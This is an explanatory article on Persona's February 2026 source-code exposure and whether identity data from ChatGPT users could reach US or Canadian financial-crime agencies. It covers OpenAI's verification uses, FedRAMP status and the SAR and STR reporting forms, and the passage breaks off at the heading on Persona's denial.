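# The Persona code exposure of February 2026 and the claim that ChatGPT identity data reach governments

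## Persona, the researchers and the dispute in outline

On 16 February 2026, three security researchers published an analysis of code that Persona, an American identity-verification company, had left readable on a public server. OpenAI uses Persona to check the ages and identities of some of its users. The code includes forms for reporting suspected financial crime to the authorities in the United States and Canada, and many readers took these as proof that the selfies and passports of ChatGPT users were going to governments. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, denied this in writing two days later. In June, the company published the outcome of a code review it had commissioned from the security firm Trail of Bits. Song (2026) wrote in *An independent code review of Persona's data practices* that the reviewers had found no evidence against his earlier statements.

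### The company and the three researchers

Song, a former Square engineer, and Charles Yeh, a former Dropbox engineer, founded Persona in 2018. The San Francisco company sells online identity and age checks to other firms. Each client chooses which checks to use. It may ask only for a selfie, from which software estimates the person's age, or it may also require a passport and a search of warning lists. In a clarification added in March to Malwarebytes' *Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona stated that it only processes the data and that its customers control how Persona handles and deletes them.

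Persona's *Customer stories* page lists OpenAI, the course provider Coursera, the finance company Brex, the communications company Twilio and the scooter-hire firm Lime. PiunikaWeb (2026) adds Roblox, Reddit and the chat service Discord, which used Persona briefly. Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, also uses Persona for identity checks. Much of the dispute arises because banks and other finance companies share the platform with games and chatbots, and it has features that only the finance companies have much reason to use.

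Another part comes from Persona's investors. Founders Fund, a venture-capital firm, has invested in Persona, which was valued at $2 billion in a May 2025 funding round. Peter Thiel co-founded both Founders Fund and Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for governments, and some readers inferred that Palantir could see Persona's data. Song denies any working relationship with Palantir. The position in *the watchers, pt. 2* (vmfunc, 2026), one of the researchers' own publications, is about right: an investment by Founders Fund does not give Palantir access to Persona's systems, though people will reasonably notice who funds a company that holds images of their faces.

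The three researchers go by the handles vmfunc, MDL and Dziurwa. vmfunc is one person, also called Celeste, but news reports often describe vmfunc as a group. PiunikaWeb wrote of "researchers at vmfunc", and TheBlaze of researchers from a website of that name. The mistake probably arose because the analysis appeared on vmfunc's own website. In *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web*, an early report for the news site The Rage, L33tz correctly writes that Celeste worked with two others and that they began by looking for a way round Discord's age check. In the summary of a later conference talk, vmfunc states that the researchers used no credentials and accessed no system.

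Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, credits all three researchers by name in *Post-incident review*. Harris disputes some of their characterisations but accepts their core finding that Persona had exposed source maps (files that turn a website's compressed code back into the form its programmers wrote).

### What a bank does with a new customer

Most of the vocabulary in the dispute comes from banking. Suppose a woman opens an account at a bank in Chicago. The bank takes her name, birth date, address and passport, and checks that the passport is genuine and that the face on it is hers. This is a know-your-customer (KYC) check. The law requires banks to do this, and many firms outside finance now do something similar by choice.

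The bank also checks her details against sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that governments forbid others to do business with. OFAC, an office of the US Treasury, keeps the main American list. The bank then checks whether she is a politically exposed person (PEP), meaning someone who holds public office or is close to someone who does. Banks must examine PEPs more closely because of the risk of corruption, but being a PEP is not an offence, and a bank can accept one as a customer.

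Suppose she shares a name and a birth date with a stranger on one of these lists. The bank holds up her account until someone has checked the match. According to an email from Song that vmfunc published, more than 99% of matches on sanctions and PEP lists are false, and the twenty entries with the most false matches account for over 40% of all false matches among Persona's customers. The 99% is a share of matches, not of applicants. The same innocent person can face the same false match at one bank after another.

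A year after our customer gets her account, large sums of cash start to pass through it and leave for another country the same day. If the bank suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US financial intelligence agency. The report is confidential, so she does not hear of it. A bank in Toronto would file a suspicious transaction report (STR) with FINTRAC, the Canadian agency.

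A company can compare a name with a published list without contacting the government that wrote the list. Filing a SAR does send a government the customer's details and the reasons for suspecting her. In a less serious case, which Song mentions, customers running a KYC check confirm the details on an identity document with the authority that issued it, such as an American state's motor vehicle department. Somebody who asks whether Persona "sends data to the government" could mean any of these, but the February dispute was mainly about reports to FinCEN and FINTRAC.

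### When OpenAI sends an account to Persona

OpenAI's oldest use of Persona is to compare new users with international sanctions lists when they sign up. Persona says in an undated case study that OpenAI wanted to keep sanctioned people out but thought it excessive to ask everybody for a government ID, so it chose a comparison that runs in the background for more than 99% of users. OpenAI kept the option of asking for further checks or a manual review. Certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the security certificates for web addresses, show that the service's address has existed since November 2023. According to Song, the service uses a name, a birth date and a country, but no picture.

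**Identity checks for developers** began in April 2025. The case study evidently predates them, since it mentions them only as an idea that OpenAI might pursue. On 14 April, Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025) reported that a support page from the previous week described a new status, Verified Organization, which developers would need to use some future models through OpenAI's API (the interface that connects other companies' software to its models). Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) records that the scheme opened almost at once. One government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days.

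A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, has a hostile but detailed walkthrough from the launch. The developer had to enter a payment method and was then sent to Persona, which required a live camera and would not accept an uploaded file. According to a later post in the thread, unverified developers in the three lowest usage tiers could not use o3 or o4-mini, while those in the higher tiers could use them but got no summaries of their reasoning. The image model gpt-image-1 was also closed to unverified organisations.

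The rules have since broadened. According to OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*, as it stood in November 2026, the company may ask for business documents, proof of an individual's identity, or both, depending on the product. An individual needs a physical government ID and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie, and can verify only one account or organisation. Anyone who fails verification keeps their existing access. The page does not name Persona. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, an undated post that was on the forum by May 2026, describes a developer stuck in Persona's organisation check after submitting a Taiwanese ID. Persona was therefore still running these checks some time after the launch, but the help page alone does not establish that it runs all of them today.

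Security researchers who want to use OpenAI's more dangerous capabilities face a separate check under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak Access. The programme started in February 2026 with automated identity verification, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members verify a government ID through Persona, and since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which is a login key tied to a physical device.

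OpenAI was still using another company, Yoti, for age checks in October 2025, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache* (2025). Persona appears in OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), announced on 20 January, less than four weeks before the researchers published. OpenAI had begun using a model to estimate whether an account's owner is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, the hours of use and the age the user gave. Adults wrongly classified as minors could recover full access by submitting a selfie through Persona. The system was due to reach the European Union within weeks. *OpenAI will estimate ChatGPT users’ ages from their activity* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that users in Italy had 60 days to complete verification.

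By late 2026 two sets of rules applied. In most cases the check is voluntary. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, in its late November version, says that when the model newly places an account under 18, the account moves to ChatGPT for Teens, a version OpenAI launched in August with extra safeguards. The owner receives an email and a prompt to verify their age, but can ignore both and keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. Where the option is available, adults who don't want OpenAI to estimate their age can also verify it through Persona without being prompted. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but never the images.

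In some places the law makes the age check compulsory. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, as updated in early December, gives Italy as the example. Italian users with active accounts verify through Persona. If they miss the deadline and OpenAI deactivates their account, they recover it through the payments company Stripe. An adult who then wants the teen protections removed must still verify through Persona.

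An adult outside those places can therefore use ChatGPT for years without showing Persona a face or a document, if the model never flags them. Their name and birth date may well have gone through the sanctions screening at sign-up, though. Much of the February coverage treated the two checks as one.

### Three levels of claim

DL News, which covers cryptocurrency, published a strong version of the popular reading. It said that a user's passport photo, selfie and video go to Persona for checking and, citing the researchers, that the same information goes directly to government agencies. L33tz had said more cautiously that, at worst, the software could file reports with the government. These two claims need quite different evidence, and there is a further step between them.

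1. The software can do it. The code contains the feature, and anyone able to read the code can confirm this.
2. A customer has switched it on. Each of Persona's clients has its own configuration, meaning the set of features that it has enabled. To know what is in OpenAI's, one needs the settings themselves or a statement from OpenAI or Persona.
3. Data went out. Somebody used the feature on a real person's details, and the details arrived. This takes a record of the transmission, or the word of the sender or the recipient.

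If the answer at one level is no, the answers at later levels are also no, at least for Persona's own systems. If OpenAI has never had access to the filing forms, for example, nobody has used them to report a ChatGPT user. A yes leaves the later levels largely open. Song told vmfunc that the code in the browser includes everything the platform offers, so the bank's reporting forms appear next to the chatbot's age check with no indication of which client has which. vmfunc thought this plausible because software of this type often works that way, but could not verify it from outside.

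There is little to dispute about the sanctions screening at sign-up, because OpenAI's product lead, Jake Brill, describes it in Persona's case study. However, the fact that the data go to Persona is not evidence that they then go to a government.

In their first post, the researchers did not always distinguish between what Persona's platform could do and what OpenAI used. In a passage that Giacomo, a subscriber to an Italian mailing list, copied out for the other members, they told anyone who had uploaded a selfie to use a chatbot that "it's now being compared against a database of every politician". The code shows that Persona has such a feature, but Song later said that OpenAI does not use Persona's PEP product at all. By 19 February vmfunc was pressing him to say which checks were active for OpenAI and which merely existed on the platform, because the gap between the two was "where most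 of the fear is coming from".

Persona's replies sometimes missed the point too. Song told Fortune (2026) that the files were front-end code, which runs in the user's browser, and that everyone's device already had it. That is a fair answer to the charge that Persona had leaked a secret, but it doesn't show what OpenAI had switched on or whether anybody's details had reached FinCEN. The FinCEN question is the hardest for an outsider to check, because SARs are confidential and even Trail of Bits worked without access to customers' data.

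## How the code was found and what the government server was

The researchers found the code with tools that anyone can use. FeedBagel's *Investigation* quotes their first post, which lists the search engine Shodan, certificate logs, DNS records (which match domain names to numerical addresses) and HTTP headers (technical details that a web server sends with a page). Shodan connects to addresses across the internet and records the responses, including each server's security certificate, which contains the domain names that the server uses. A search for a company's name can therefore turn up servers that the company has never advertised.

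The malware archive vx-underground described the search in a joking post that Dataconomy (2026) reproduced. According to the post, the researchers searched Shodan for Persona and found an odd server with the names openai-watchlistdb and openai-watchlistdb-testing. Those names started the argument about OpenAI's sanctions screening, but the code came from a different address.

That address was onyx.withpersona-gov.com. Browsers generally reject a certificate unless its issuer has entered it in the public logs, so a new web address tends to become visible almost as soon as it exists. The first certificate for the onyx address appears in the logs on 4 February 2026, and according to vmfunc, Shodan indexed the server the same day.

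Persona owns the domain and uses it to prepare a version of its service for federal agencies. The server ran on Google's cloud. No government operated it, although the domain name looks official and vmfunc called the server a "government endpoint". Harris says that the domain has never had a federal customer and holds no customer data.

A developer added an AI-written summary of the first post to *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, and it gives the code's exact location as app.onyx.withpersona-gov.com. Anyone with a browser could download 2,456 source files, totalling 53 megabytes, from that server without a password. The files' path began with /vite-dev/. Vite is a tool for building web applications, and vmfunc recognised the path as the one it uses in development mode, while programmers are still working on the code.

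In an email to Song, vmfunc described the exposed files as the full code of the dashboard, the web application that Persona's clients work in. The exposure did not include the servers and databases behind the dashboard, so Dataconomy's statement that Persona had exposed "its entire internal codebase" is too broad.

The researchers called their methods passive. That fits their searches of Shodan and the certificate logs, which involved only records held by third parties. Downloading the files required sending requests to Persona's server, but the server was open to anyone, and Song himself said publicly that nobody had hacked or breached the company.

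### What a source map contains

Programmers write code with long names, line breaks and notes to one another. Before the code goes on the web, a program called a minifier shortens the names and removes the spaces and notes, so that pages load faster. In an invented example, which has nothing to do with Persona's code, a programmer writes:

```
// Dana: ask for a second document if the first has expired
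function needsSecondDocument(document, today) {
  return document.expiryDate < today;
}
```

The browser receives:

```
function n(e,t){return e.expiryDate<t}
```

Both versions do the same thing. A patient reader of the short one can work out that it compares an expiry date with something, but would have to guess why, and Dana's note has gone. The source map is a third file, which looks roughly like this:

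```
{
  "sources": ["documents/expiry.ts"],
  "names": ["needsSecondDocument", "document", "today"],
  "mappings": "...",
  "sourcesContent": ["// Dana: ask for a second document if ..."]
}
```

The "mappings" entry links each position in the compressed file to a position in the original. In Harris's example, column 4823 of line 1 in the compressed file corresponds to line 47 of components/Form.tsx. A programmer tracing an error can then see the original line rather than its compressed form.

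The optional "sourcesContent" entry holds the complete text of the original files, including notes. In a passage that Giacomo copied, the researchers explain that they opened the map and wrote the files in sourcesContent to disk, which gave them the whole project with its folders and required no reverse engineering.

Harris compares a source map to a lookup table and argues that it makes code easier to read without revealing anything that "isn't already there". This is right about what the code does, but not about the comments in it. Persona's comments included employees' names, which compressed code would not normally have contained. The researchers used these names to compile a list of employees, which they included in their first post. Song told vmfunc that some of these people were interns and new graduates, and that they were receiving violent threats. vmfunc removed the list.

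vmfunc reports that another comment in the code, beside references to encryption keys, mentions "depending on obfuscation", meaning that protection relies partly on the code being hard to read. Harris says the front-end code contains no keys, secrets or credentials. He also says Persona disguises some of this code to make its fraud detection harder to study, but does not rely on the disguise as a main defence. The comment may refer to that disguise, but Song had not explained it when vmfunc published their correspondence.

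### What code in the browser can prove

Front-end code draws the screens and sends requests to the servers. Someone who finds a form in it can be confident that programmers built the form, and can read its fields and button labels. This was true of the forms for reporting suspicious customers.

The front-end code can't show what a server does with a request. Harris says that Persona's servers treat every request from a browser as potentially hostile and determine who a user is and what that user may do. If so, a client's browser can hold the code for a form that the server wouldn't let that client use.

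Old code can also stay in place while customers move to a newer version. The files contained two versions of the check for politically exposed persons, with a remark that they were incompatible. Song told vmfunc that the guidance on such checks had changed over time and that Persona has to move customers from one version to the next. The files don't show which version a particular bank uses, or whether it uses either.

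Likewise, the servers might have a connection to an agency or product even if the front-end code never mentions it.

Harris's main defence, which Song also gave Fortune, is that the code was already public. Harris says the code on the onyx server was "functionally identical" to what any visitor to Persona's dashboard downloads, and that Persona's help centre, technical documentation or dashboard covers every feature in it. Persona used to publish source maps on its main site. It stopped to make casual reverse-engineering less convenient, not because it thought they were a vulnerability.

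A shared front end probably also explains why a platform built for US agencies includes forms for reporting to Canada. If Persona gives every customer the same front end, a Canadian bank's forms will appear on the government server whether or not any agency has a use for them. vmfunc asked Song why the forms were there, but Song had not answered that question when vmfunc published.

vmfunc turned the shared front end against Song. If nobody reading the code can tell what one customer uses from what the platform merely offers, vmfunc argued, Persona should not have left readable code on a server meant for governments.

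The files can't show whether OpenAI has turned a feature on or off, which limits what Persona can prove from them as much as what the researchers can. This is a slightly odd reason to keep the code secret, since hiding it would leave the public knowing less about OpenAI's settings. Song said that Persona's contracts restrict what it can say about a customer and that such statements normally go through internal review.

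### The afternoon of 16 February

Harris gives this timeline, in Pacific time. An engineer created the onyx subdomain at 12:35 am on 4 February to test a more resilient setup that spread the service over several machines, and left source maps on because they help with debugging. The researchers published their post at 2:30 pm on 16 February. Persona's security team heard about it at 5:10 pm and disabled the subdomain at 5:34 pm.

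The team therefore took 24 minutes to remove the files, but the files had stayed up for about three hours after the post made their location public. The subdomain had existed for more than twelve days. vmfunc told Song that the response was fast, but it could not undo the exposure because people had already archived the code.

Harris dates the first direct contact with vmfunc to 7:10 that evening. The earliest email in vmfunc's published correspondence is from Song, sent at 4:10 the next morning. In it, Song mentions that he had also tried Twitter, which may explain the gap.

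On this timeline, Persona learned of the exposure from the post. Websites can publish a file called security.txt that lists where outsiders can report a flaw. The onyx server's file listed a programme run by Bugcrowd, a company that collects such reports for its clients, but the file had expired on 1 November 2025. When vmfunc pointed this out, Song promised to update it.

Harris's review focuses more on Persona's practices than on the exposed files. The company kept source maps off its main dashboard but had no clear rule for test servers and no automatic scan to catch them there. Its engineers judged that the maps gave away no secrets. Harris agrees, but thinks the company should also have asked how an exposed server would look to outsiders, given that it handles identity documents. An informal codename had ended up in a public web address. Engineers had more freedom in setting up test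 servers because those servers hold no customer data, and there were too few safeguards against a mistake like this one.

Persona has banned publicly accessible source maps on every server, and Harris announced a firewall rule that would reject requests for them even if someone included them by accident. The company also planned to give test servers the same basic protections as its other servers, use descriptive names for public addresses, and consider during security reviews whether something "could" appear insecure to a reasonable outsider.

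Harris, Persona's director of security, calls the engineer's decision mistaken but reasonable given the unclear policy. Song was blunter, telling vmfunc that it is never good to serve readable source code to the public web. He also said his team had not yet begun an in-depth security review of the project. The fixes should prevent a repeat, but they will also make Persona's software harder for outsiders to examine, and they give users no new way to learn which checks a company has switched on.

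### Whether Persona had FedRAMP authorisation

The researchers wrote that the code came from a FedRAMP-authorised server and that Persona had been authorised since October 2025. On 24 February, Harris wrote that Persona "is in the process of pursuing FedRAMP authorization". Both statements are partly right, because FedRAMP authorises services at different levels.

MarTech Series' *Persona Achieves FedRAMP® Authorized Status to Expand Identity Verification Solutions* explains that FedRAMP's Low level is for data whose loss or exposure would do limited harm. The Moderate level is stricter and covers data whose exposure would do serious harm. "Ready" is a preliminary status, not an authorisation. Chang (2025), Persona's head of privacy and product compliance, announced on 7 October 2025 in *Persona’s FedRAMP® Authorized status expands fraud prevention and identity verification options* that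 Persona was Authorized at Low and Ready at Moderate.

FedRAMP's own records fit that announcement. In 2025 the programme began a pilot called 20x, which relies more on automated evidence and less on periodic paper audits. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, the first phase ran from April to the end of September and was limited to Low authorisations. FedRAMP received 26 complete submissions and finished reviewing 13 of them in that time. Applicants did not need an agency sponsor, and FedRAMP offered those that passed a 12-month authorisation and priority for the Moderate level.

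The second phase, which tested the Moderate level, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). *FedRAMP 20x moves to testing automated assessments in Phase 2 Pilot* (Mull, 2026) reports that 13 services won places in mid-January. According to an update to Chang's announcement, Persona was one of the 13 and received Moderate authorisation on 10 April 2026. In May, Persona for Government was among the 20x authorisations in the FedRAMP Marketplace, the official catalogue of these services.

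When the researchers published, Persona was authorised at Low and had applied for Moderate. The researchers were right about October. Harris's sentence is true only of the Moderate level. Because it doesn't name the level, it reads as though Persona had no authorisation at all, even though Harris mentions a "FedRAMP-validated environment" a few lines later. Persona received the Moderate authorisation less than two months after the exposure.

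vmfunc at first assumed that FedRAMP's assessors had examined the exposed server, and asked Song how it could have passed. Song answered that the researchers had found a new cluster, or group of machines, which Persona was building because the original assessment had called for better reliability. Song said the assessors had examined the older cluster, where the source maps were not visible. Harris adds that the new cluster ran in a separate Google Cloud project, isolated from the assessed system. vmfunc accepted that this made the lapse less serious.

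Public records can't confirm Song's account, because the FedRAMP Marketplace lists products, not individual servers. Song sent vmfunc screenshots of an internal request, submitted on 10 February, to upgrade to "fedramp-onyx-0002", with a return to "fedramp-0001" as the fallback. vmfunc noted that nobody outside Persona can authenticate the images. If they are genuine, they support Song's account, since there was an older system to go back to. They also suggest that the exposed cluster was the planned replacement for the government service, which would put it closer to real use than "test environment" implies.

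### Federal customers

FedRAMP authorisation lets a company offer its service to federal agencies as having passed the programme's security assessment. It doesn't give the government access to the data of the company's other customers, or mean that any agency has bought the service. The FedRAMP Marketplace also includes the design tool Figma, the file-storage company Box and OpenAI's own ChatGPT Enterprise.

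In May 2026 the Marketplace listed one authorisation for Persona under 20x and none under the older process. That one was probably the pilot's own approval rather than an agency customer, because the 20x entries for OpenAI, Google and Perplexity also listed one each. Box, which went through the older process, had 51.

Persona had no official federal agency customers in June, according to FedTech's *Why Pivot To Serve the Federal Government, and Why Now?* (2026). It did have state, municipal and university clients. In Georgia, for instance, people who transfer a property deed online must now verify their identity through Persona, though they can still do it in person. Song had told vmfunc in February that Persona had no federal contracts and that anyone could check this because such contracts are public.

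By then, Persona's plans, or at least its public account of them, had grown. In February, Song described the contracts it was pursuing as "entirely for the purpose of employee account security", such as checking the identity of federal staff who work remotely. By June, FedTech was reporting that Persona was in talks with several agencies about services for the public, particularly account recovery and eligibility for benefits. Persona also saw an opportunity at the IRS, which runs tax returns through 76 identity filters and asks the people it flags to prove who they are before they get a refund.

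Song's statement may have been accurate about the contracts under discussion in February, but Persona now hopes to check members of the public who claim benefits or tax refunds. He also told vmfunc that Persona did not want ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, or any other part of the government to use its technology for surveillance. He did not mention a contract term that would enforce this intention.

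### The name Onyx

Song brought up ICE because the onyx subdomain shared a name with Fivecast ONYX, an AI surveillance tool that ICE had bought for $4.2 million. The subdomain appeared on Persona's government domain twelve days before the researchers published. vmfunc reminded Song that the administration was deporting people on a large scale at the time, and told him that the shared name was bound to raise questions.

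The researchers reported from the start that they found no reference to Fivecast, ICE or immigration enforcement in any of the files, but the rumour of a link with ICE persisted. Song told vmfunc that this rumour was causing the most severe harassment of his staff.

He said the name came from a colleague's favourite Pokémon. Harris adds that the Pokémon is Onix, a creature made of several boulders, and that the engineer thought it suited a system made of several machines. Harris describes Fivecast ONYX as an unrelated product that ICE had "previously used", and concedes that putting the codename in a public address was a mistake.

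As evidence, Song sent screenshots of a work ticket with a picture of the Pokémon and of a colleague confirming the story in the company's chat. vmfunc replied that somebody could have created the ticket at any time after 4 February, and that the chat messages dated from the day Song first emailed. Both points are fair, but the only evidence for a connection was ever one ordinary word, which is also the name of a gemstone.

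The missing references in the code are weaker evidence than they seem, because a link on the servers would not necessarily appear in the front end. Persona's lack of any federal customer is stronger evidence, because ICE is a federal agency and a contract with it would normally be on the public record. vmfunc eventually called the Pokémon story "unverifiable but plausible".

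## The forms for reporting people to FinCEN and FINTRAC

The code contains the reporting forms that alarmed readers. According to the summary of the first post in *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, it has a complete module for suspicious activity reports (SARs), where someone at a client company can prepare a report, press a button labelled "Send to FinCEN" and follow the report's status. A separate form produces suspicious transaction reports (STRs) for FINTRAC. Its drop-down menu lists seven project names: Anton, Athena, Chameleon, Guardian, Legion, Protect and Shadow.

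The module can both file SARs directly and export them, although the summary describes the module's reports as direct filings, not exports. Persona's *Filing a SAR with Cases*, a help article for clients, explains that a client can send the finished report from inside Persona or download it and upload it to FinCEN's website. A report's status in Persona is weak evidence of what FinCEN has received, because Persona marks a report "Filed" as soon as an employee exports it for manual filing, before the employee has uploaded it.

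A copy of Persona's public help article from before the exposure covers validating, exporting and e-filing a SAR. This supports Harris's claim that the code revealed no hidden features, at least for SARs. Few people outside banking would have had a reason to read the article.

### Who must file with FinCEN

FinCEN's (2026) instructions for SARs, last revised in April, list the businesses that must file the reports. They are banks, casinos and card clubs, money services businesses (such as firms that transfer money or cash cheques), securities brokers, mutual funds, insurance companies, futures brokers, home-mortgage lenders and the government-sponsored housing-finance companies.

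The usual trigger is a transaction, or an attempted one, of at least $5,000. For money services businesses the figure is generally $2,000. The business must report it if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from;
- the customer arranged the transaction to get round the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for this customer, and the business can find no reasonable explanation;
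- the customer is using the business to commit a crime.

Banks must also report suspected crimes by their own staff, whatever the amount, and suspected crimes of $25,000 or more even if they can't identify a suspect.

A business has 30 days to file after it first detects facts that may justify a report. If it has no suspect by then, it can take up to 30 more days to look for one. If a bank finds terrorist financing or an ongoing money laundering scheme, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately.

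The report has five parts. Four cover the person under suspicion, the suspicious activity, the institution where it happened, and the institution that is filing. The fifth is a written narrative. FinCEN wants as much information as the filer has.

Nobody at the bank or acting as its agent may tell a person involved in the transaction about the report, even if the report was voluntary. The ban exists because a launderer who knew about the report could empty the account before an investigator read the report. Government officials who know of a report are under a similar ban, and FinCEN's regulations don't allow them to release one in response to a request for non-public information or for use in a private lawsuit. A ChatGPT user who wanted to know whether anyone had filed a SAR about her could not find out by asking the company, making a records request or suing.

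Federal law also protects financial institutions from all civil liability for these reports, including voluntary ones. A bank that is unsure about a customer therefore risks little by reporting her.

### The Canadian version

Canada has no minimum amount for STRs. According to FINTRAC's guidance, a business must file one when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" that a transaction is connected with money laundering or terrorist financing. The business must be able to point to facts that would lead a similarly trained person to the same conclusion, but it doesn't have to prove or verify its suspicion. This standard is lower than the "reasonable grounds to believe" that Canadian police need to get a court order for a company's records.

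FINTRAC illustrates this with an invented customer, Ms. Green. She deposits $9,900 in cash at one branch of her credit union. The next day she deposits a $20,000 cheque at another branch and splits it between two accounts. On the third day she has $20,000 sent to a car company. The credit union decides it has reasonable grounds for suspicion and reports all three transactions together.

The credit union must file "as soon as practicable" after reaching its conclusion, with no fixed deadline in days. A longer delay needs a better explanation. The rule against tipping off is worded more narrowly than the American one, and forbids telling anyone about the report with the intention of prejudicing a criminal investigation. FINTRAC also warns businesses not to ask a customer unusual questions that might alert them.

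FINTRAC's *Suspicious Transaction Report (STR)* (2023), a draft of the form, has fields for a person's address, date of birth, occupation, employer and identity document, and for the username, device identifier and IP address behind an online transaction. An identity check collects much of this information, which is one reason a company like Persona would offer banks both products. According to its guidance, FINTRAC has uncovered networks of suspected launderers through details as small as a nickname or an email address.

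FINTRAC reviews every STR and passes on what it thinks investigators can use. It sent out 6,236 intelligence packages in the year to March 2025, according to its *2024–25 Annual Report*. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police received 2,316 of them, and financial intelligence agencies in other countries received 345, so what a Canadian bank reports can end up abroad.

### The seven project names

The project names caused more alarm than anything else on the form. Each one belongs to a partnership in which banks, police and FINTRAC work against one kind of crime, and FINTRAC describes them all in its annual report. The first post said Persona "files Suspicious Activity Reports with FinCEN and tags them with intelligence programme codenames", and PiunikaWeb called them "internal codenames". Both descriptions are misleading, because the names are public and the menu is on the Canadian form, so they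 have nothing to do with reports to FinCEN.

| Project | Crime | Lead organisation, where FINTRAC names one | Disclosures, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anton | Illegal wildlife trade | Scotiabank | 24 |
| Athena | Money laundering in British Columbia and across Canada | – | 24 |
| Chameleon | Romance fraud and "grandparent" scams | – | 85 |
| Guardian | Fentanyl trafficking | CIBC | 108 |
| Legion | Illegal cannabis | – | 51 |
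| Protect | Human trafficking | BMO | 316 |
| Shadow | Online sexual exploitation of children | Scotiabank and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 57 |

A disclosure here is a piece of financial intelligence that FINTRAC gives to the police or another authority. The rows add up to 665, but FINTRAC's total is 650, presumably because some disclosures concerned more than one project.

Protect, the oldest of the seven, dates from 2016. In a grandparent scam, a caller pretends that the victim's grandchild is in custody and needs bail money. Anton is named in memory of Anton Mzimba, the head of security at a South African nature reserve, who was murdered in 2022.

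The menu of project names in Persona's code follows an official FINTRAC list. FINTRAC's draft form has a field called "Public-Private Partnership Project Name", whose options are the seven names in Persona's code plus an eighth, Gemini. The annual report also omits Gemini, so Persona's programmers were probably working from a later version of the list. A bank that suspects a customer of selling fentanyl can mark its report "Guardian", which presumably helps FINTRAC's analysts find it. Any software that prepares STRs for Canadian banks would need a similar menu.

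A new rumour began on 19 February after vmfunc posted a signed statement from Song without the emails that explained it. The statement mentioned Legion and Shadow, and some readers took it as confirmation that the projects linked Persona to the US government. Song objected that both were Canadian programmes. vmfunc agreed that neither had anything to do with Persona and apologised for posting the statement on its own, but pointed out that people had been connecting the names with conspiracies from the first day.

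### One report from start to finish

Suppose the woman from the first section who opened an account in Chicago told the bank she was a schoolteacher. On 4, 5 and 6 May 2026 she deposits $9,400, $9,200 and $9,500 in cash, and each time she wires the money abroad the same day.

If any of these deposits had exceeded $10,000, the bank would have had to file a currency transaction report, even if it thought her innocent. She has stayed just below that limit. In its April revision, FinCEN added that transactions near $10,000 don't justify a SAR on their own unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the currency report on purpose. Here the bank also has the wires, and a total of $28,100 in three days that a teacher's salary doesn't explain.

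The bank handles such matters in Persona, where an alert opens a case on 7 May and an analyst at the bank picks it up. According to Persona's *AML Case Management & SAR Filing Overview*, he can run more checks on the customer, attach documents, add comments, work through a checklist, track the deadline (6 June in this case) and pass the case to a colleague. When he has finished, he changes its status to "Ready for BSA Officer Review". The BSA officer is the employee responsible for the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires these reports.

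A bank employee then has to write the report. Only employees with the right permissions can create, view or file a SAR. The employee fills in the form, writes the narrative and clicks "Validate", and Persona marks each part with a tick or a warning. Once the warnings are gone, the bank can download the file and upload it to FinCEN's site.

To send the report from Persona, a bank needs credentials for Secure Data Transfer Mode, FinCEN's name for a direct connection between a filer's computer system and FinCEN's. FinCEN grants them to the filing institution, and a bank that has never used such a connection must ask FinCEN's help desk for them. Persona's *Updating SAR filing configurations* explains that the bank then enters its FinCEN username and password in Persona's settings. A separate set of credentials lets the bank practise before it reports a real person.

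FinCEN now has the customer's details and the bank's reasons for suspecting her, and she is not told. The bank decided to report her and filed the report under its own login, but if it used e-filing, the data passed through Persona's systems. In a public statement that vmfunc quotes, Song said "we do not send your identity to the government". That is hard to reconcile with this customer's case unless "we" excludes software that carries out a client's instructions. Song did add that financial companies can file reports through the platform.

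L33tz raised the possibility that the software could file automated reports. Persona's older help article describes e-filing as automatic, but "automatic" seems to refer to the delivery, because the instructions have someone compile and validate the report first. Canadian rules leave some room for automation, because FINTRAC recommends as a best practice, but doesn't require, that a person assess transactions flagged by software.

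### Whether OpenAI could file one

As at the start of the Chicago example, OpenAI compares new users with sanctions lists and asks some of them for a document or a selfie. The similarity ends there, because there is no bank account to watch and proving one's age is not a financial transaction. Even in Canada, where STRs have no minimum amount, they must be about a transaction.

OpenAI also doesn't belong to any of the groups that FinCEN requires to file, such as banks, casinos and money services businesses. FINTRAC's draft form has a similar list for Canada, which includes accountants, estate agents, British Columbia notaries and dealers in precious metals. Nothing on that list resembles OpenAI, though it dates from 2023 and Canada has been bringing new sectors into the system. Under these rules, OpenAI has no legal duty to file SARs or STRs about people who use ChatGPT. If it set up a subsidiary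 to transfer money, the subsidiary might have to report suspicious transfers, but a failed age check would still not be reportable.

A fake passport would not obviously change this. Even an insurance company, which is on FinCEN's list, does not have to file a SAR about a false claim unless it has reason to think the claim relates to money laundering or terrorist financing.

A company can also report voluntarily. FinCEN's instructions describe voluntary reports as something financial institutions do, so it isn't clear how FinCEN would treat one from OpenAI. Even if FinCEN accepted such reports, OpenAI would have to enrol as a filer, obtain credentials, enter them in Persona and have its staff write up users on a form designed for bank transactions. It seems to have little reason to do this, since it could contact the police directly about a dangerous user, and the authorities could demand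 a user's data with a subpoena or a warrant.

Persona's case study on OpenAI describes the sanctions screening but doesn't mention reports to any agency. This is only slight evidence that there are none, because a marketing document might well omit them.

### Persona's denial

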